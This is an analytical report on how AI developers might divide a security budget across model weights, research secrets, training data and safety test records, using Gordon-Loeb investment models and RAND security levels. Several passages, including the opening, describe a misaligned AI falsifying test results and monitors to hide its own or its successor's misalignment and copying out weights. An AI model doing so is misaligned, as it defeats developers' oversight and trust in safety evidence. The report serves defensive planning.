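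The worst compromise for alignment assurance is one that changes a model and also hides the change. If someone falsifies only the test results, a working monitor may still reveal a problem. An intruder in the cluster's management network might be able to alter the model, the test results and the monitor, so that the checks still agree with one another. A misaligned AI that helps to train, test and monitor its successor might be able to do the same without breaking in.

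### How the goal changes the order

A developer that mainly wants to prevent misuse should start with the weights of its most dangerous models, including any helpful-only versions. The tools that detect misuse by customers probably come next, followed by research secrets that make dangerous abilities easier to build. Training data also matters because, as Banerjee points out, a backdoor could let anyone who knows a password bypass a model's safeguards without stealing anything.

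If the goal is to keep a technical lead, research secrets move up. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms have given developers about three times as much effective computing power each year, while the computing power used in training has grown about fivefold. Together, these multiply to a 15-fold increase:

3 × 5 = 15

A rival that stole all the new algorithms but couldn't get more chips would get only the threefold part of the gain. A thief without the means to use the secrets could still sell them to someone better equipped.

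The order of protection changes again once the rival has caught up. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 project, argued in the talk *Security* that competitors would then have much more reason to sabotage each other. If AI was already speeding up AI research, a company might permanently lose its lead after even a short interruption, though nobody knows how short an interruption would be enough. Protecting compute clusters from sabotage would then matter more than it does for a company far ahead. Thiergart also warned that stolen research secrets could help an attacker plan better sabotage.

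To know whether a model is aligned, developers should first protect test results and monitoring records, followed closely by training data, checkpoints and the cluster's management network. A model can become misaligned without any attacker, and sound tests and monitors may reveal this. Protecting training data from tampering helps only when someone is trying to subvert the model. Keeping the weights secret matters less for this purpose, since theft alone doesn't change what the developer knows about its own copy.

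That order is less certain if the developer faces a state that can plant a well-hidden backdoor. Ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor even if nobody had interfered with them, so protecting the training data and checkpoints from tampering might be more useful than protecting the tests.

### How the attacker changes the order

Criminals gain more from theft than from tampering, while a state might target any of the five assets. A state would have most reason to alter test results if it had already tampered with the model and wanted to hide this, so altering them would usually be the second step in its attack.

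Evaluation results could be the first target for people inside the company. An executive under pressure to release a product might want a failed test to look like a pass, and wouldn't need to change the model to do it. A misaligned AI would have a similar reason to hide evidence about itself or its successor.

The people and models with the most direct reason to falsify safety evidence may already have access to the systems that store it. Even a company with excellent protection against theft should therefore keep copies of test records where neither the model nor the team releasing it can change them.

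### Stolen weights or false evidence

Suppose one company has lost a copy of its model's weights but has sound evidence about the model. Another has kept its weights secure, but someone has altered its test results so that a misaligned model appears aligned.

The company that lost its weights can't get the stolen copy back, but it knows a good deal about what the thief has. Its test results can help governments decide which dangers to prepare for, and they still apply to the company's own copy if the thief didn't alter it. The stolen model is still just as dangerous, though. If it could help someone build a biological weapon, this company has the more urgent problem, and protecting weights first would have been the right choice.

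For alignment assurance, false safety evidence is worse than stolen weights, because a company relying on it may not know that anything is wrong. The company might let the model work on its internal systems, help train a successor and produce more safety evidence. False evidence can also lead to theft, since a misaligned model with enough access could try to copy out the company's weights.

Corrupted alignment tests would leave a company worse off even if its model happened to be aligned. The company would have no good reason to believe the model was safe, and it might use the same tests on the next one.

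The best argument on the other side is that a company can recover from false evidence but not from theft. If it discovers the tampering a week before release, it may only need to fix the test system and rerun the tests. But the harm grows with every decision people make before the company finds the tampering. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, although there was no sign that anyone had tried to hide it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August. If a misaligned model had done some of that work, rerunning its original tests would show what was wrong with the model but wouldn't fix what it had helped to build.

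## How to divide a limited security budget

How much a developer should spend on protecting an asset depends on what the spending would achieve, as well as on how much harm a compromise would do. The most important asset may already be well protected, or so hard to protect that the money would do more good elsewhere. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) proposed the best-known model of this choice, which covers spending on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

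### When one more dollar saves one dollar

The model covers one asset at a time. The potential loss, L, is the cost of a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attempts one. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attempt succeeds against the company's current defences, so the expected loss is vL. If the company spends a further z on security, the chance of success falls from v to S(z,v). Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers this chance by less than the one before, and that no amount of spending brings it to zero.

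The net benefit of spending z is the loss avoided minus the money spent:

(v − S(z,v)) × L − z

Because returns diminish, the company should keep spending until the next dollar saves exactly one dollar:

−(dS/dz) × L = 1

One of the simplest functions that fits these assumptions is S = v ÷ (az + 1), where a measures how well money works. Suppose a is one millionth per dollar, so that the first $1 million halves the chance of a breach. Suppose also that L is $10 million and v is 0.5. These figures are purely illustrative. Solving the equation gives:

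z = (√(avL) − 1) ÷ a = (√5 − 1) × $1 million = about $1.24 million

| Spending | Chance of a breach | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus expected loss | Saving from the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $5.00 million | $5.00 million | $5.00 |
| $0.5 million | 33% | $3.33 million | $3.83 million | $2.22 |
| $1.24 million | 22% | $2.24 million | $3.47 million | $1.00 |
| $3 million | 12.5% | $1.25 million | $4.25 million | $0.31 |

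Spending $3 million instead of $1.24 million would make the asset safer but leave the company about $780,000 worse off.

If v were 0.1, the best amount of new spending would be zero, with existing defences taken as given. The company would still expect to lose $1 million, but the first extra dollar would reduce that loss by only a dollar, and each later dollar would reduce it by less.

### The 37% rule and its exceptions

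Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions, S = v ÷ (az + 1)^b, where b is at least 1, and S = v^(az + 1). They proved that for both families the best spending is always less than vL/e, where e is about 2.718. This limit is about 37% of the expected loss, or $1.84 million in the example with v = 0.5. The best spending is often much lower, and for the function in the example it never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

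Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, showed that the same ceiling applies much more widely, whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. A company would meet this condition if it could choose among many independent protections, buy any fraction of each, and start with the best value.

The proof is short. Let R be the expected loss that remains when the company has spent the best amount, z. At that point, one more dollar would reduce R by a dollar, which is a proportion of 1/R. Every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion, so the original expected loss must have been at least R × e^(z/R). Therefore:

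z ÷ vL ≤ (z/R) × e^(−z/R) ≤ 1/e

Without Lelarge's condition, the rule can fail. Gordon and Loeb had left open whether 37% was a ceiling for every function that met their assumptions. In 2006, Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it wasn't. Willemson's main example is a threat that a company can remove completely by spending a fixed sum, b:

S = v × (1 − z/b)^k, for spending below b

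A slightly adjusted version meets all the original assumptions, and optimal spending can come close to 50% of the expected loss. If the function can also be slightly less smooth, with a second derivative that need not be continuous, optimal spending can come arbitrarily close to 100%. This happens when k is close to 1, because returns then hardly diminish and it is worth spending more until the threat is almost gone.

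The extreme cases matter less in practice than they seem to. With k = 1.01 and the value of b that leads to the most spending, a company would spend about 95% of its expected loss to be less than 4% better off. If it stopped at 37%, it would give up a benefit worth only about 2% of the expected loss.

Choosing the function is a bigger difficulty. Willemson points out that there is no reason to assume that either of the original families describes any real threat, and none of these works estimates S for an AI developer. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple way to find the probabilities. They still recommend the 37% ceiling as a general guide, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), which describes their new paper with Lei Zhou on AI-driven attacks. They advise companies to keep updating their estimates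 as threats change.

### Why the most vulnerable asset may not get the most money

Where to spend depends on how much risk the next dollar removes, and money may do little to protect a very vulnerable asset. The table compares the two families, again with *a* set to one millionth per dollar and *L* to $10 million.

| Vulnerability | Best spending, S = v ÷ (az + 1) | Best spending, S = v^(az + 1) |
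|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0 | $0.36 million |
| 0.5 | $1.24 million | $1.79 million |
| 0.7 | $1.65 million | $2.57 million |
| 0.9 | $2.00 million | $0 |

In the second family, protecting something that is almost certain to leak is extremely expensive. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell one of its businesses. So many people may know about the sale that watching them all would cost more than it saved. A training technique may be in the same position if hundreds of researchers know it and rivals can partly infer it from a product.

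That conclusion changes if security also deters attackers. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) describes an earlier model by Matsuura in which spending reduces both the chance that an attack succeeds and the chance that anyone tries. If the deterrent effect is strong enough, it makes sense to spend heavily even on very vulnerable assets.

A practical guide to the model, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), shows how the most vulnerable asset can get less money for the opposite reason. In its example, an imaginary manufacturer sorts its databases by potential loss and vulnerability, then decides how much to spend on protecting each one, $1 million at a time. The example assumes that spending reduces vulnerability fastest in the most vulnerable databases, because their problems are the easiest to fix. The table shows how much each additional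 $1 million saves on two databases, each with a potential loss of $100 million.

| Next $1 million | Saving on a database with v = 0.8 | Saving on a database with v = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | $70.0 million | $45.0 million |
| Second | $7.0 million | $8.3 million |
| Third | $1.7 million | $2.9 million |
| Fourth | $0.6 million | $1.4 million |

With unlimited funds, the company would spend $3 million on the more vulnerable database and $4 million on the other. With only $3 million in total, it would spend the first million on the more vulnerable database and the other two on the less vulnerable one. The limited budget makes the company stop sooner, but the company still spends each million where it saves the most.

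This method can undervalue defences that protect several assets at once. Suppose $1 million spent on a cluster's management network would reduce the expected loss from weights, training data, test results and logs by $400,000 each. A team responsible for only one of these assets would see the spending as a waste of money, although it would reduce the total expected loss by $1.6 million. Gordon and Loeb's model doesn't cover investments that each protect several assets with related risks. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) extended the model to cover some shared defences.

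### When other people bear the loss

A company that follows the model counts only its own losses. If thieves used a stolen AI model to attack hospitals, the developer might lose customers and face lawsuits, but the patients would suffer most of the harm.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension that counts harm to outsiders as well as the company's own loss. Suppose a breach would cost the developer $10 million and everyone else $90 million. Using the function from the first example, the developer would spend $1.24 million if it counted only its own loss. The best spending for the full $100 million loss would be about $6.07 million, nearly five times as much.

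Laws can reduce this gap by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Farrow and Szanton used legal cases to estimate roughly how much harm outsiders suffer and how much of it the law makes companies pay for. Fines for breaking a safety policy are less effective unless they are proportionate to the harm. A $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53, would do little to reduce a $90 million gap.

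Companies also affect one another's security. Lelarge modelled a network in which an infected computer can infect others, so anyone who buys protection also makes everyone else a little safer. Because part of the benefit goes to others, people in the model always spend less than would be best for the group. In some cases, they become less willing to buy protection as more of their neighbours do, because going without becomes safer. In other cases, they become more willing, but then everyone may wait for someone else to start.

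Better security at one AI developer may send a thief to a rival with an equally dangerous model. Companies could then spend a great deal to outdo one another without making theft of such a model much less likely, which is a reason to set a common minimum standard of security.

### When the loss has no price

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model. They assume a company is risk-neutral, meaning it considers a 1% chance of losing $100 million no worse than a certain loss of $1 million. They accept that this is unrealistic for very large losses, which most people would pay extra to avoid, and write that the model isn't meant for protecting national or public assets.

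Some of the losses an AI developer has to consider, such as deaths from a biological weapon or the effects of false safety evidence, may have no agreed price.

Rough estimates can lead to very different budgets. In the first example, with v at 0.5, raising the potential loss from $10 million to $1 billion raises the best spending from $1.24 million to about $21.4 million. The budget grows more slowly than the loss, but a developer that can't tell which loss estimate is closer to the truth has little idea how much to spend.

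RAND's security levels start with an attacker, and capability thresholds start with what a model can do, so neither requires putting a price on a catastrophe. Someone still has to judge how much a loss matters when deciding whether a model needs level 3 or level 4, but people may find it easier to agree on a level than on a price.

### When attackers choose the weakest route

In the original model, the chance of an attack stays the same whatever the company does, but a real attacker may switch to an easier route, as in Schneier's example of the safe. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that there are three routes to a model's weights, which would cost an attacker $1 million, $2 million and $4 million. The developer has $3 million to spend, and each dollar it spends on a route makes that route a dollar more expensive to attack.

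| How the developer spends $3 million | Cost of route A | Cost of route B | Cost of route C | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before spending | $1 million | $2 million | $4 million | $1 million |
| All on A | $4 million | $2 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| $1 million on each | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| $2 million on A, $1 million on B | $3 million | $3 million | $4 million | $3 million |

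The best plan is to strengthen the weakest route until it matches the next weakest, then strengthen both together. Once the two routes cost an attacker the same, money spent on only one of them achieves nothing, because the attacker will use the other. This differs from the Gordon–Loeb model, where every dollar does some good. Copae and colleagues use trade-off curves to apply similar reasoning to a whole attack tree.

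The developer has to know which route to its weights is weakest, and it cannot wait for a theft to find out, because it cannot recall stolen weights. Paying testers to look for the weakest route may therefore be worth more than further improving a route that is already strong.

It makes sense to make attack routes equally difficult when they all lead to the same asset. This doesn't mean every asset should be equally hard to attack, because some are worth more to attackers and some would do more harm if lost.

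Game-theoretic models assume that the attacker also weighs costs and benefits. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) compares one such model with Gordon and Loeb's. It finds that Gordon and Loeb's model recommends too little spending for a wide range of vulnerabilities, and that a rational company might spend as much as the whole potential loss, well above 37% of the expected loss. The best level of spending can also jump from everything to nothing as the vulnerability changes.

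A likely reason for these results is that an attacker who expects to lose money may not attack. Spending just enough to deter the attacker could prevent the entire loss, while spending slightly less might prevent very little. The answer therefore depends heavily on what the attacker wants. A criminal gang may give up when a theft stops being profitable, but a state that wants a military advantage may be willing to lose money on the theft.

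Farrow and Szanton extended the Gordon–Loeb model to cases where defending one target shifts attacks to another. If protecting the weights leads an attacker to target research secrets instead, a developer should subtract the extra expected loss on the secrets from the benefit of protecting the weights.

### When protection comes in steps

Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can always buy a little more security. They acknowledge that real purchases are often larger, but argue that companies can usually spread the spending out or reverse it. That may be true of staff and software, but the argument is less convincing for a shielded building.

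Suppose a package of security measures costs $4 million and reduces the chance of a $10 million breach from 50% to 5%, but only when it is complete. It lowers the expected loss from $5 million to $500,000, so it is worth buying even though it costs 80% of the original expected loss. Half the package costs $2 million and does almost nothing. If a company has two assets that each need such a package and only $4 million to spend, it should complete one package, because giving each team half of what it asked for would waste the money.

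Kanai and Matsuura studied how companies behave when protection comes in steps. Their model is based on a planned Japanese system that rates companies' security from three to five stars, so customers can see which suppliers are safe. Under the model's assumptions, a company that joins spends just enough to earn a rating, because extra security that doesn't bring another star isn't worth its cost.

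Kanai and Matsuura then simulated what happens as more of the market adopts the system. Companies move to three stars when adoption reaches about 11%, to four at about 66% and to five at about 98%. But if three stars cost 50,000 units instead of 60,000, companies never move on to four, because the extra business doesn't justify the larger added cost. They call this the "checkbox compliance trap".

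The trap could affect AI developers if governments or large customers reward meeting a minimum standard but offer little for exceeding it. A subsidy or rule that brings every developer up to RAND's level 2 might leave them there. These results come from a simulation with invented costs and identical companies, so they show how a trap could arise, not how likely it is. Kanai and Matsuura note that their model understates how useful subsidies are, because it treats cheaper certification as weaker security.

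The original Gordon-Loeb model covers a single period, so it can't help a developer decide when to start a building that takes five years. The SL5 Task Force begins with the slowest work because of such lead times. The model also leaves out waves of attacks, which matter because a flaw in widely used software can bring many attackers at once. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) adds both time and waves of attacks.

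### What security costs besides money

The model's only cost is the money a company spends on security, but strong security also slows research. Suppose a measure costs $10 million to install and slows a research division with a budget of $1 billion a year by 5%. The lost work is worth $50 million a year, so the purchase price is only one-sixth of the first year's cost. The rule about the last dollar still works if the company counts both costs, but few measures come with a reliable estimate of the slowdown.

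Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this tension to be worse for research secrets than for weights, because protecting secrets means restricting how people talk, travel and work.

Compartments also concentrate knowledge in a few people, which is a less obvious drawback. Colleagues outside a compartment can't point out mistakes made inside it. The few people who understand a whole training run also become harder to replace and more attractive targets for bribery. At level 5, when nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, a company might have no one who can check whether a model's training data, weights and test results are consistent with each other. That could weaken alignment assurance even while protecting the secrets.

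The restrictions on staff become personal at level 4. Employees have to report certain relationships, get publications approved and go through a screening when they leave a secure workspace. They also have to take holidays and rotate duties, partly so that others can notice irregularities while the usual person is away. This may also reduce the danger of relying on a few people. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow no exceptions to the operating rules even when systems are down, so a failed monitor might stay broken until someone with the right clearance arrived.

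Some researchers would probably leave rather than accept such conditions. If a company lost its best safety researchers this way, its evidence might be well protected but lower in quality.

The people who decide on security often don't bear all of the burden it creates. Maryland Smith Research notes that finance chiefs tend to control the budget while security chiefs are responsible for the results, and suggests linking senior executives' pay to security. In an AI company, much of the burden falls on research teams as lost time, which doesn't appear in either chief's budget. A security team could therefore choose a cheap measure that wastes everyone's time over a more expensive one that hardly affects them.

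### Why RAND doesn't rank the measures

A developer that can't afford every measure in a security level would benefit from knowing which to buy first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that order to each company because it depends on the company's circumstances, and because they wanted to help security teams without prescribing too much.

They also decided against matching particular measures to particular kinds of secret. The same training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in its developers' memories, and a thief could get it from any of them. They defined each level as a bundle of measures because no single measure is enough when separate methods of attack can each succeed.

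The value of a security measure depends on which route to theft is easiest. Encrypting documents helps a great deal if they are the easiest thing to steal, but very little if researchers discuss the contents in cafés. A fixed ranking would give the same advice in both cases.

Each level includes the measures below it, so the levels provide a partial order. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the main concern at level 2 is to leave no blind spots. A company that can't afford all of level 3 can therefore finish level 2 first, then spend the rest of its budget on whichever attack route its testers find easiest.
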